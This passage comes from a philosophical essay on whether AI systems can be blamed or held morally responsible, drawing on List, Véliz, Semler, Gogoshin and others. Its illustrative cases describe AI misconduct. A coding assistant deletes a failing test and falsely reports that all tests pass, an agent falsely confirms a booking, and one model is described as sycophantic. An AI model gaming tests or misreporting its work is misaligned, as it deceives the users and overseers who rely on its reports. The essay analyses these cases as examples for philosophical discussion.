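List argues that social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. If the best explanations of something's behaviour have to mention its beliefs and goals, he argues, that is a provisional reason to think they are real. This would make "the company wants higher profits" more than shorthand for what its managers or shareholders want.

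A company can also reach a decision that none of its members agrees with. Suppose the three directors of a ferry company are deciding whether to install a warning light on the bow doors. They agree to install it only if the danger is real, the light would work and the company can afford it. They then take a majority vote on each question.

| | Is the danger real? | Would the light work? | Can the company afford it? | Should the company install it? |
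|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director thinks that the company shouldn't install the light, but the votes commit the company to installing it. Formal results by List and Pettit show more generally that a group can't always adopt the majority's opinion on every question and keep its views consistent. If the company installs the light, it isn't obvious that any director should answer for the act as his own.

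Something isn't responsible just because it has goals, though, or because blaming it would fill a gap in responsibility. A hurricane may do great damage that is nobody's fault, but that doesn't make it responsible. List sets three conditions for responsibility: the agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgement, have or be able to get the information it needs, and have control over its choice. He thinks well-organised companies can meet them, partly through ethics committees and compliance departments. Pettit calls such a company "conversable" because it can reply with reasons when someone objects to what it is doing. Being conversable comes close to answerability, which Altehenger and colleagues don't claim for Tesber.

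In 2021 List didn't think AI systems met these conditions, but he saw no reason in principle why they couldn't. Engineers might try programming moral constraints directly, which would make a system easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write morality down as a complete set of rules. Or they might train the system on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. List also suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, running on people and procedures instead of electronics.

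But a company contains people, unlike an AI system. When a victim's widow writes to the ferry company, someone opens the letter, may feel ashamed, and can raise the matter at the next meeting. The company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its staff do. List acknowledges this and answers that only the response of the company as a whole matters, whatever mechanism produces it. If so, an electronic mechanism could also suffice. But the example of companies can't show that such a mechanism is possible, because every company that responds to moral reasons has moral agents inside it.

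People also relate differently to companies and AI systems. Directors and staff make up a company, and their attitudes together determine its attitudes, whereas the developers of an AI system only create it and influence how it behaves. List thinks this can make an AI system more independent than a company, since it may keep operating with little human input. This independence helps show that the system is a separate agent, but it also means the system lacks the people who give a company its moral sense.

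Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, think the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does companies, which it can fine or break up without assuming that they have unified minds or moral emotions. On their view, it matters that the agent pursues goals, can follow or violate norms, and stands to gain or lose by what it does. For the near future, however, they place responsibility for AI agents with the producer or the user.

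### Desires that somebody installed

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor groups are morally responsible. In their argument from a robot's history, they compare robots to manipulated people, because engineers installed goals and values that the robots can't get rid of.

Manipulation cases come from the debate about free will. Suppose neuroscientists secretly alter a kind man's brain one night so that he cares only about money, and the next evening he does what Travis did. He knows what he is doing and does what he most wants, but many people think he doesn't deserve to suffer for it. Philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility argue that everyone is in the same position as this man. If determinism is true, genes and upbringing that nobody chose fixed everyone's character. Compatibilists have to find a relevant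 difference between him and everyone else or accept that he is responsible.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that this debate is mainly about desert. Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele, two of its main contributors, ask whether it would be fair to blame the manipulated person in a way that harms him, and a claim about attributability leaves that question open. Hakli and Mäkelä might mean that manipulation undermines attributability too. But Travis would still be ruthless even if a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him so, and disapproval of what he did would still be fitting. The same would be true of Tesber, no matter who wrote its goals.

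This is convincing for someone who has been ruthless all his life, but less so for the kind man. His wife might say that it wasn't really him in that taxi, and she would have a point, because the new desires clash with everything he stood for the day before. If she is right, history can affect whether a trait is someone's own. But history matters in his case because the new desires displaced earlier ones, and Tesber had none to displace. Tesber is more like a person whose makers shaped him from birth.

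So Tesber's desires can still be its own even though someone installed them. They may also show that the company is ruthless, if it knowingly built a taxi that cared only about profit. List compares designers to parents, who are not normally responsible for what their grown-up children do. But developers, unlike parents, can often change what they made, so the comparison works better for a system they can no longer change.

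Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä that designed systems generally lack autonomy and so aren't responsible, but he allows that some kinds of design might avoid the problem. He thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve into moral agents, so that their values don't come directly from an engineer. An evolved system, like a child, wouldn't have chosen its first values. But List (2024) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely doesn't require him to have controlled everything that formed his character.

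### Whether a language model has stable desires

Tesber has one fixed goal, so it is easy to say what it wants. A language model can write like a ruthless taxi boss in one conversation and a kind nurse in the next, so it is harder to say what it wants, if it wants anything.

List approaches this through Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting something's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. He requires the stance to work better than an explanation that mentions no such states. A simple chess program doesn't pass, because a rule that maps each position to a move describes it just as well. A system might pass if it were too complex for such a description to be practical. It needn't be active all the time, and List likens a model that is idle between prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

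Critics object that language models give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, and that they may be only "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to statistical patterns. In reply, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a model may predict text better if some of its internal states track what the world is like. Such states could count as beliefs, so whether a given model has them is largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of places and times that held up when the prompts varied.

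This is evidence about beliefs, but blameworthiness depends on desires on Arpaly and Schroeder's account. A model could represent the world very accurately without having any desires.

The evidence about goals is less favourable. Chai and Railton (updated July 2026) say that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. They also say that chatbots have no unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. They mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change meant to make it more agreeable made it sycophantic. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI systems' behaviour as only appearing goal-directed, because it derives from objectives that people programmed or trained into them. But a goal can come from training and still be real, as the discussion of Tesber's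 origins showed. The better objection is that a model's goals may change whenever its instructions do.

Suppose a company tells a language model to run a taxi service and maximise profit. On the functionalist theory, a desire is intrinsic only if it doesn't depend on a more basic one. The model pursues profit because it was told to, and it would pursue punctuality instead if told to do that. So, unlike Tesber, it doesn't want profit for its own sake. If it has any intrinsic desire, it is more likely a desire to follow instructions, or to produce the kind of answer its training rewarded.

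On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, if a language model has no working mechanism that strengthens some responses after a reward, it may have no intrinsic desires, and then it can't show good or ill will. Models in many products lack such a mechanism because their reinforcement learning stops before the public uses them. Altehenger and colleagues avoid the problem by imagining that Tesber has a learning mechanism of its own.

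A functionalist could look for desires that stay the same when a model's instructions change. The model might refuse to help kill someone whether it is told to act as a taxi dispatcher, a soldier or a character in a story, and it might give up other goals to refuse. That would be some reason to say it wants to avoid killing people. If a small change of wording made it help, it would have learned at most to refuse certain kinds of request.

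The same check applies to the false confirmation from Tom's agent. If the agent reports success whenever that would please the user, across many tasks and despite instructions to verify, then on the functionalist theory Tom could fairly call it indifferent to the truth. If it just misread the website, the error shows nothing about its will. Tom can't tell which is the case from one false confirmation.

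## The view that blaming AI should be judged by what it achieves

Some philosophers think Tom can work out whether there is any point in blaming his agent even if he never finds out whether it is indifferent to the truth. They first ask what good the practice of blaming does, and then how much of that good would remain if the target were a machine.

Schlick's account of responsibility was an early view of this kind, but it was mainly about how punishment and reward give people motives to behave better. Later writers have found many more uses for blame, some of which hardly involve the offender.

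### What blame does, and what remains when the target is a machine

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, go through these uses one at a time. They leave open whether AI systems can be blameworthy, a question they take up with Schulte in the paper about the two taxi drivers. They consider AI systems with something like beliefs and goals, and they count many things as blame, including shouting at someone, silently resenting her and calmly unfriending her online. Their first premise is that blame has several valuable functions, meaning good effects. Their second is that if blame would still have enough of these effects on a new kind of target, people have a pro tanto reason to extend it to that target, meaning a reason that others may outweigh.

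Retributivists hold that it is good in itself for a guilty party to suffer harm. Altehenger and Menges reject that idea, and they think it wouldn't apply to blaming machines anyway, because blame probably couldn't harm a machine. Blame hurts most people, but current AI systems plausibly have no painful experiences, and supposing that they generally want to avoid blame would take a lot of anthropomorphism.

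Protest does better because it can serve a purpose without any response from its target. When Tom tells Nadia that she can't treat him like this, he is standing up for himself, whether or not she agrees. People also protest against what long-dead slaveholders did, and against dictators who will never hear of it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. The pedestrians can object to this ranking and show each other that their safety matters, even if the car understands nothing.

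The comparison with the dead is weaker than it looks, though. On the usual accounts of protest, to blame someone is to challenge a claim implicit in what they did, such as that the victim doesn't count. A slaveholder made that claim and could have answered for it while he was alive. If the car's conduct expresses no claim of its own about pedestrians, protesters can reject only the claim made by the people who set its priorities. The protesters would then be using the car as a stand-in for the company, much as demonstrators use an effigy.

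Blame can also signal what the blamer stands for. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas have developed this idea, and Altehenger and Menges illustrate it with a colleague who tells a racist joke about another colleague. Someone who objects angrily shows the victim that she supports him and shows everyone else which norms she will defend. The signal is informative because such reactions are nearly automatic and so hard to fake. It can work just as well when the target is a machine. If a robot waiter served white customers before everyone else, a diner who objected aloud would send the same signal to the people around her, even if the robot didn't understand it.

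Blaming AI probably serves this function better than the others, but it depends on a sincere reaction. If a diner regards the robot as an appliance and scolds it for effect, other people have less reason to trust the scolding.

The case of moral conversation is more mixed. Tom's complaint to Nadia invites her to explain herself, and she may come to see what she did as he sees it. In a paper accepted in April 2023, Altehenger and Menges doubted that AI systems, including ChatGPT, could take part in such a conversation, because not even their designers could explain why they reached one conclusion and not another. An AI agent can now often give a detailed account of what it did, and people can check part of that account against its log of commands. It is much harder to check whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its behaviour, and nobody has shown that it can sincerely ask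 for forgiveness.

Altehenger and Menges argue that part of blame's function would survive even if no machine ever became a partner in conversation. People today discuss the crimes of the Nazis with one another, which helps them recognise moral reasons and avoid doing anything similar. They can discuss the self-driving car in the same way. That seems right, but people can have such a discussion without blaming the thing that caused the harm. A landslide that buries a school can start an equally serious conversation about who allowed the school to stand there.

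Altehenger and Menges also discuss blame as a way of managing relationships, an idea they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Their example adapts Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. A butler draws up a careless staff plan, so his employer gives the job to someone else. They then imagine an AI system in the butler's place. The household trains it to put the staff plan first, but after a long time it starts to favour searching the internet for deals. This leads to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals, and the household stops relying on the system. They think the employer and the household are doing the same kind of thing, as are donors who give less to a charity that has misused their money.

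The functions of blame are benefits, but the argument so far leaves out costs and other ways to get the same benefits, so it supports only a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems. Altehenger and Menges also don't say how many functions are "enough". They add that their argument doesn't show that anyone is obliged to blame AI systems.

### Whether the practice asks for more than good behaviour

Gogoshin (2021) starts from the same point in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* but goes further, arguing that some robots could actually be responsible because blame and praise require less of people than philosophers usually suppose.

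One of Gogoshin's examples is a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, which gives him a reason to keep future promises. But the resentment isn't what made breaking the promise wrong, and he may learn only to avoid his friends' anger without caring about promises themselves. Praise has the same weakness. People seldom ask why someone behaved well, so a person who helps only because others are watching gets the same thanks as one who sincerely wants to help. Gogoshin concludes that through these practices "we are programming one another" to follow rules.

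If so, a responsible agent is someone who can reliably behave as the moral norms around her require. Gogoshin distinguishes this capacity from moral autonomy, which is acting for the moral reasons themselves. She doesn't expect robots to have moral autonomy and thinks that only some people do. But a robot that reliably kept to the relevant norms would still be a responsible agent, and on Strawson's picture it would belong to the moral community. She doesn't think that being designed to behave this way would disqualify it, and cites Susan Wolf's point that a person incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for her kindness.

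Gogoshin is right that people often misjudge motives, but motives can still matter to the practice. Similarly, a doctor who has only symptoms to go on can still be treating the disease. Tom would drop his resentment if he learned that a lorry had hit Nadia's car, even though she would still have failed to turn up. A helper who turns out to have been showing off usually loses some of the credit.

Gogoshin's test also has an odd result for adults who consistently break moral norms. She says they lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, so a lifelong swindler would be less responsible for his frauds than a dependable robot would be for a rare lapse. She might accept this, since she wants people to care much less about what wrongdoers deserve and more about improving future behaviour. But that would change the practice of blame, and her argument was supposed to start from the practice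 as it is.

Gogoshin leaves it to others to say whether engineers can program moral norms or build systems that learn them. Robots can't feel guilt, so a victim who blames one may get no satisfaction and be unable to forgive it. Gogoshin calls this a "blame vacuum" and accepts that it could lead to moral scapegoating. She proposes institutions that take responsibility on behalf of wrongdoers who can't do so themselves, and that give victims somewhere to turn. She thinks many human wrongdoers need such institutions too. She also concedes that it might never be appropriate to blame a responsible robot openly, because an agent can be responsible without being a suitable target for active blame.

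Her later work is more sceptical about blame itself. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame merely for what they have done, but argues that this matters less than people think because the whole system of blame and praise is badly flawed. She cites research on the harm that system does and would direct attention to the people and agendas behind AI. If blame does people less good than its defenders claim, Altehenger and Menges's case is also weaker, because extending blame to machines would bring smaller benefits.

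### Which practices machines should join

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) want philosophers to stop asking what makes something a moral agent, because they think the debate has stalled. Deborah Johnson requires inner states such as beliefs and desires, while Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a system interacts with its surroundings, can change without immediate outside influence, and can adapt how it changes. But we have to judge others' inner states from what we can observe, so a machine that behaved enough like a moral agent would raise the same practical problems whichever side was right. Behdadi and Munthe also find that participants in the debate often mean different things by "moral agent" and so disagree less than they think.

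They propose asking instead how far, and in what ways, people should include machines in practices that normally assume responsible participants. The answer would depend on how valuable the machine's task is, whom the machine might harm and how including it would affect society. They mention Sven Nyholm's idea that machines could share responsibility with the people they work with, and John Sullins's comparison of machines to dogs bred and trained for a job. They suggest comparing very advanced machines to children, whom adults treat as increasingly responsible as they grow up.

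An advantage of this approach is that the answer can differ from one role to another. A hospital might require a diagnostic system to give reasons for every recommendation but leave the doctor to apologise for a wrong one.

Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge that if social benefits can justify holding a machine responsible, they might also justify holding infants or people with severe intellectual disabilities responsible. The natural reply is that this would be unfair to them, while nobody can be unfair to a machine. But that reply is a claim about what machines are like, so the approach can only postpone the question of the machine's nature.

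Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, takes a compromise position. He looks for general ways of holding many kinds of things responsible, which for machines include sanctions and corrections from which a system can learn. This amounts to a thin form of accountability. He also proposes systems that can report why they produced an output, which gives them a thin form of answerability. His position is more guarded than Gogoshin's reading of it, on which a machine with the features relevant to attributability, answerability or accountability can be responsible in the corresponding sense.

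Tigard doesn't extend to machines the fuller responsibility that humans have, and he concedes that his mechanisms differ from it. He also concedes that accounts based on consequences may not explain people's attitudes or properly distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else. In a short follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) says that AI systems aren't similar enough to us in kind to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He also expects sanctions to work less well on a system that is more intelligent than the people imposing them.

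### A scolded coding assistant

Leila maintains the website of a patient-transport company. She asks her coding assistant, an AI agent that can edit and run code, to fix a fault in the booking form. It reports that it has fixed the fault and that all the tests pass, but it has deleted the one test that failed. Leila finds out an hour later. In the team's shared channel, where the assistant also takes its instructions, she writes that it deleted a test and lied about it, and that this is a disgraceful way to work. The assistant apologises, restores the test and fixes the form.

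The scolding has affected the assistant, at least until the conversation ends, though later conversations would change only through a saved note or further training. But Leila could probably have got the same result by telling it to restore the test and never delete one again. That instruction is also more precise, since anger shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

Altehenger and Menges point out that a machine that had learned from blame wouldn't give in to weakness of will, as people do, and that a well-programmed one wouldn't respond with counter-accusations. This assumes that the machine learned the right lesson. If the developer trained the assistant to attract fewer complaints, the assistant might stop deleting tests or get better at hiding the deletions.

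Leila has changed more than the assistant has. She now reads every edit to the test files and has removed the assistant's permission to delete them. This is the relationship management that Altehenger and Menges describe. These changes help patients like Tom more than anything she typed, and she could have made them without being angry.

Her colleagues have learned something too. Omar, who joined last month, sees that the team takes false test reports seriously. Another colleague objects that the assistant had only been told to get the tests to pass, and the two agree on a rule about what assistants may edit. Several of the philosophers Gogoshin surveys think that blame often brings disagreements about norms into the open like this, and that people then adjust the norms to new circumstances. Teams new to working with AI agents probably have many such norms to settle.

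The company that developed the assistant has learned nothing, because nobody has told it.

If Leila had been working alone at midnight and had typed the same words into a private window, nobody would have seen the signal, and no discussion or new rule would have followed. She would still have stood up for honest work, if only to herself, and the assistant would still have restored the test. So most of the value of her outburst came from its audience. She could have given that audience much of the same benefit by posting a warning that the assistant sometimes deletes tests and reports success. Her anger may have added some force, though, since people ignore a dry warning more easily than a furious colleague.

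### Useful blame that doesn't fit

One objection is that these benefits don't show that the assistant deserves blame. If someone offered Leila a thousand pounds to resent the assistant, she would have a reason to try, but the offer wouldn't make her resentment any more fitting. Improving Omar's habits is a better motive than money, but it is also irrelevant to whether the assistant showed her ill will.

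Altehenger and Menges accept much of this. They say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is also fitting and deserved, which requires a blameworthy target. But they think one of the main reasons not to blame the blameless is that blame harms them, which is unfair or undeserved. If blame can't harm a machine, that reason doesn't apply, and the benefits may be enough to justify blaming it anyway.

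This answers the charge that blaming the assistant is unfair, but the blame may still be mistaken. Resenting the assistant means seeing it as having shown too little good will. If it has no will at all, Leila is mistaken about it, even if she has wronged nobody. Even if a better-run team would make that mistake worth accepting, it is hard to keep resenting something once you believe the resentment is mistaken. If she only pretends to resent the assistant, the signal is no longer sincere.

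A defender could appeal instead to calmer responses, such as ceasing to rely on a system, which Altehenger and Menges count as blame. Leila's decision to take away the assistant's permission is a fitting response of this kind. But she would also stop relying on a clock that ran slow, and nobody would say she was blaming it. Strawson would say she was taking the objective attitude, which people who exempt AI systems already recommend. If blaming a machine involves nothing more than this, they have no reason to object to it.

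A response in between is to disapprove of the system's priorities, which an assistant, unlike a clock, may have. If Altehenger, Menges and Schulte are right that a machine can lack a concern it ought to have, Leila's judgement that the assistant doesn't care about the truth could be fitting as well as useful. The argument from usefulness therefore depends on their other argument. Leila, like Tom, would also need more than one case to support her judgement.

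### Blaming the maker instead

Critics can also accept the view's standard and argue that blame achieves more when people aim it at the developer. The developer can change the assistant for every customer, has money to pay for damage, and employs people who can be ashamed. Leila's anger doesn't reach the developer if she expresses it only in the channel. It may also distract from her own part in what happened, since she accepted the report without looking at the changes. Whether blaming machines takes the pressure off people is an empirical question, but if it does, the harm could easily exceed the benefits.

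Altehenger and Menges consider this a valid worry but compatible with their conclusion, because a stronger reason can outweigh a pro tanto one, and sometimes people should blame only the company. They also point out that in some cases no human being is at fault, so blaming the machine doesn't help anyone escape blame they deserve. How much this second point helps depends on how common such cases are. Leila's case isn't one of them if the developer knows that its assistants sometimes fake their test results.

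Their remaining reply concerns cases where the person at fault is absent. The robot waiter's designers may be on another continent when it ignores a customer. A diner at the next table who snaps at the robot immediately shows that customer support. She could show it at least as clearly by turning to him and offering to complain to the manager with him. But Altehenger and Menges need only some situations in which reacting to the machine is the best option, and it would be surprising if there were none.

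Leila isn't in one of those situations, because she can both scold the assistant and report the problem to the developer. Scolding it may help her own team, but only the report gives the developer a chance to stop the assistant from deleting another team's tests.

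## Whether a responsible agent must be conscious and able to suffer

Leila's coding assistant apologised when she scolded it, but the scolding probably didn't hurt it. Many philosophers think this is the main reason it can't be responsible. This dispute is more fundamental than the others because better performance by AI systems wouldn't be enough on its own to settle it.

Being conscious here means having experiences that feel like something, such as the taste of coffee. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness and distinguish it from access consciousness, which a mental state has when processes such as memory and reasoning can use its content. Sentience usually means the ability to feel pleasure and pain. A being that experienced colours but found nothing pleasant or painful would be conscious but unable to suffer.

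### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that behaves just as she does but has no experiences. Philosophers invented it to argue that there is more to the world than physical things. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Imagine a zombie copy of Nadia who breaks her promise to Tom, blushes when he complains and offers to drive him next time. But she feels no shame, and she has never felt let down herself. Véliz thinks that neither this zombie nor an algorithm can be a moral agent, for the same reason:

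1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand why it matters whether others are hurt.
2. To understand this, it must know from its own experience something of what pleasure and pain are like.
3. A being that isn't sentient has no such experience.
4. So it can't act for moral reasons, and it isn't morally responsible.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. She allows that an agent needn't have had the same experience, since someone who has never given birth can want to relieve the pain of a woman in labour. Feelings also motivate people. Someone who imagines injuring another person may flinch, and Véliz agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. For a system that feels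 nothing, she says, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights.

Some of her supporting claims are out of date. She wrote that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with reasons, and her examples included the software that for-profit colleges use to find vulnerable customers. The claim no longer fits agents like Tom's, which may change their plans when someone gives them a reason. But her main argument doesn't depend on it, because she excludes even a zombie, which would respond to what people say better than any current system does.

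Véliz argues that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, because it makes moral emotions such as guilt possible without guaranteeing them. This is her reply to the objection that psychopaths can feel pain yet show no remorse. She also cites research that links callousness to a higher tolerance of pain. That fits her view, but the people studied all feel some pain, so the correlation can't show what a being that felt none would fail to understand.

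Suppose a drug removed all of the real Nadia's feelings for one evening but left her memory and reasoning intact. If she emptied Tom's bank account that evening, few people would exempt her from blame. So an agent doesn't seem to need feelings at the moment it acts. If Véliz is right, the agent does need something that earlier experience leaves behind, such as knowing what a loss is like. The question is then whether an agent that has never felt anything could learn enough about loss in some other way.

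### Four capacities without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious. She imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent but isn't conscious. She picks the four capacities that seem most likely to require consciousness and argues that none of them does.

The robot must be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so take her passport to Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, and Semler objects that if getting what one wants causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things. This objection doesn't refute the phenomenological theory from the case of the taxi Tesber, on which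 a desire is a disposition to have feelings. The disposition is different from the feelings it produces, but a being that can't feel can't have it.

The robot also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Semler thinks that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. A robot that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. The philosopher Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares an agent without them to a blind woman whose device tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can work out a lot about colours, but he thinks she can't grasp how they are connected with moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even why. He also thinks it would be too strict to say she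 has no concept of red.

The next requirement is responsiveness to moral reasons. If Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and be able to change his decision because of it. Semler argues that feelings can help with this but aren't necessary, and that fear or self-interest often makes people decide worse. Véliz says that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. But Semler thinks nobody would conclude that a person had been unresponsive to reasons on learning that no feelings had influenced her long series of careful moral decisions.

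The last capacity is moral understanding, which someone who only follows a moral rulebook lacks. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, move from the reasons to the conclusion and back, and do the same in similar cases. The list doesn't include feelings. The robot would represent what others feel (cognitive empathy) but not feel it with them (affective empathy). Semler thinks cognitive empathy can supply all the information the robot needs. She points out that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

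Semler's octopus example supports her claim less than it seems to, because people know what suffering is like in their own case and may be extending that knowledge to the octopus. She concedes that the people in her examples are conscious and that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Her examples of action have the same problem. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland may not feel like anything, but Kaitlyn has plenty of other experiences, so the example doesn't show that a being with no experiences could have beliefs. Semler replies that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and what a slight acquaintance with pain would add.

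Véliz has a plausible answer to this. Much of what is bad about pain is how it feels. The zombie could learn that people avoid pain, but people also avoid queues, and it would have to rely on what they say to know how differently bad the two are. It would know why hurting Tom is wrong only at second hand, like someone who knows that a piece of music is beautiful because the critics agree. But people don't usually exempt someone from responsibility because their moral understanding is second-hand. Someone who keeps promises only because she was brought up to, and can't say what is wrong with breaking them, is still responsible when she breaks one. So Véliz has a good case that the zombie's understanding is incomplete, but a weaker case that this exempts it from responsibility.

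Another difficulty is that a robot without feelings would need some other motivation to care what happens to others. Semler replies that most philosophers deny that people act only for their own pleasure, and that a being without feelings could still want others to do well. This returns to the dispute about desire, since Véliz would deny that the robot could want anything.

In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that current AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. She and Véliz therefore agree that Tom's booking agent isn't responsible, but they disagree about what would have to change before a successor could be responsible.

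### Punishment and the retribution gap

In his 2007 paper on killer robots, Sparrow gives a different reason for requiring the ability to suffer. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to deserve punishment, and that punishment must be able to make its target suffer. Dismantling a robot that had killed civilians wouldn't punish it if it couldn't suffer, so on his view the robot wouldn't be responsible. Véliz similarly calls locking a robot in a cell "mere staging", because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

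One reply to Sparrow is that being responsible differs from being held responsible. A murderer who dies in a car crash while escaping can't be punished, but he is still responsible for the murder. Sparrow could answer that the murderer was at least the kind of being that could suffer. Sparrow would then have to explain why the capacity to suffer matters, since what the man did, and why he did it, would be the same whether or not anyone could punish him.

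Semler relies on this distinction, but her view of punishment makes her position harder to defend. She assumes that an agent without consciousness isn't a moral patient, so nobody can wrong it. She infers that people could treat it in whatever way gets the best results, including destroying it, reprogramming it repeatedly, or punishing it in advance or for wrongs it didn't commit. But if innocence makes no difference to how people may treat an agent, they are hardly holding it accountable. Sanctions might still deter such an agent, as fines deter companies, but people would then be managing it, which is part of what Strawson calls the objective attitude.

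In 2016 John Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" for a related problem. After a robot causes harm, people may want someone to suffer for it, but Semler notes that robots aren't appropriate targets of retributive blame. If no human is culpable either, nobody deserves the punishment people want. Suppose a carefully engineered self-driving taxi kills a man because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. An insurer can compensate his family, and the law can make the company pay even though it wasn't negligent. The family may still want to see someone punished who deserves it, and money can't provide that.

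This gap would remain even if Semler is right about moral agency. A taxi that was a moral agent could be responsible for the death, which would close the responsibility gap, but it still couldn't suffer for what it had done. Semler concludes that people shouldn't put artificial moral agents in positions where retributive blame is important. Those who reject retribution altogether, as Altehenger and Menges do, will think the family's wish, however understandable, gives nobody a reason to make anyone suffer. Even so, the wish could do harm if it led the family to turn on an engineer who had done nothing wrong.

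### Reactive attitudes without feelings

People who take a full part in blame and repair also resent, feel guilty and forgive. Whether a machine without feelings could do the same depends partly on whether emotions require feelings. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the quick argument that they do, but doesn't claim to have decisively shown that machines can have emotions. Dong An (2025) goes further, arguing that a functional grasp of emotion would let an AI system express reactive attitudes such as resentment.

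Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess describe what guilt might look like in a company, and Semler applies their account to machines. On this account, a guilty company believes that it is responsible, concentrates on its own failings, pays compensation and changes whatever led to the offence. Semler accepts that this gives people everything they want from guilt "in a functional sense". But she thinks that when a company spills oil into the ocean, people also want someone to feel bad about it. The company as a group can't, though its staff might, and an artificial agent would have no staff.

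She makes a similar point about relationships. If Bert has only been pretending to love Ernie, their relationship isn't authentic, and Ernie should think differently of it once he finds out. The comparison doesn't fully fit a machine that says its regret is purely cognitive, because that machine, unlike Bert, isn't deceiving anyone. If Tom learned that his neighbour was a zombie who had never claimed to feel anything, he couldn't complain that she had lied about regretting the missed appointment, but he might still be dismayed that she had never minded. The same dispute includes whether an apology requires felt remorse.

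Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a functionally sophisticated AI system might be a fitting object of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern, even if it isn't conscious. This would make the system a moral patient, but not necessarily a responsible agent. Love can be fitting where resentment isn't. Strawson counted the love between two adults as a reactive attitude, alongside resentment, but parents also love a newborn baby without thinking that it could deserve resentment. Antill's claim therefore gives at most slight support to the idea that people could fittingly blame a machine that feels nothing.

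### Decisions that may call for a conscious agent

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler assumes that developers have built moral agents that aren't conscious, and asks whether it would then matter who makes a moral decision. If two human doctors are equally good at medicine and moral reasoning, there seems to be no reason to prefer one over the other. Semler rejects the corresponding view about human and artificial agents, which she calls "Indifference".

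Two cases from her thesis show why. Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue so she can get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh this against the other customers' needs. Semler thinks an artificial moral agent could do that perfectly well. In the other case, a commander has to decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on an operation that may kill her. Here it seems to matter that the commander is human, even if an artificial one would consider everything relevant and decide just as competently.

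Semler explains the difference by two asymmetries. The first is in moral status, since human agents can be wronged but artificial ones, she assumes, can't. An artificial agent would have to sacrifice itself to save a human from even a minor rights violation, if no other human interests were at stake, while humans would owe it nothing. The second is in affect, or felt emotion. An artificial agent could know that Eleanor was afraid and take this into account, but it couldn't feel for her or feel guilty if she died. Semler concludes that people have reason to prefer a human for decisions that call for a genuine relationship or for the parts of responsibility that involve feelings.

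Anyone who accepts Antill's claim will doubt the asymmetry of moral status but, as Semler points out, needn't doubt the asymmetry of affect. The case of the commander is convincing, but a human commander may also feel nothing when he sends Eleanor out, and Eleanor would then have some ground for objecting to him too. Semler can accept this, because she says she isn't favouring humans for being human. But an army can't check in practice what its officers feel, so if it reserved such decisions for humans, it would be using being human as a rough sign of having the right feelings.

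Someone who thinks moral agency is only a matter of behaviour can reach a similar conclusion. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho draws on Strawson's account of the reactive attitudes to argue that even if robots could become moral agents by behaving as well as humans do, a moral difference between robots and humans would remain.

### If only accountability requires feeling

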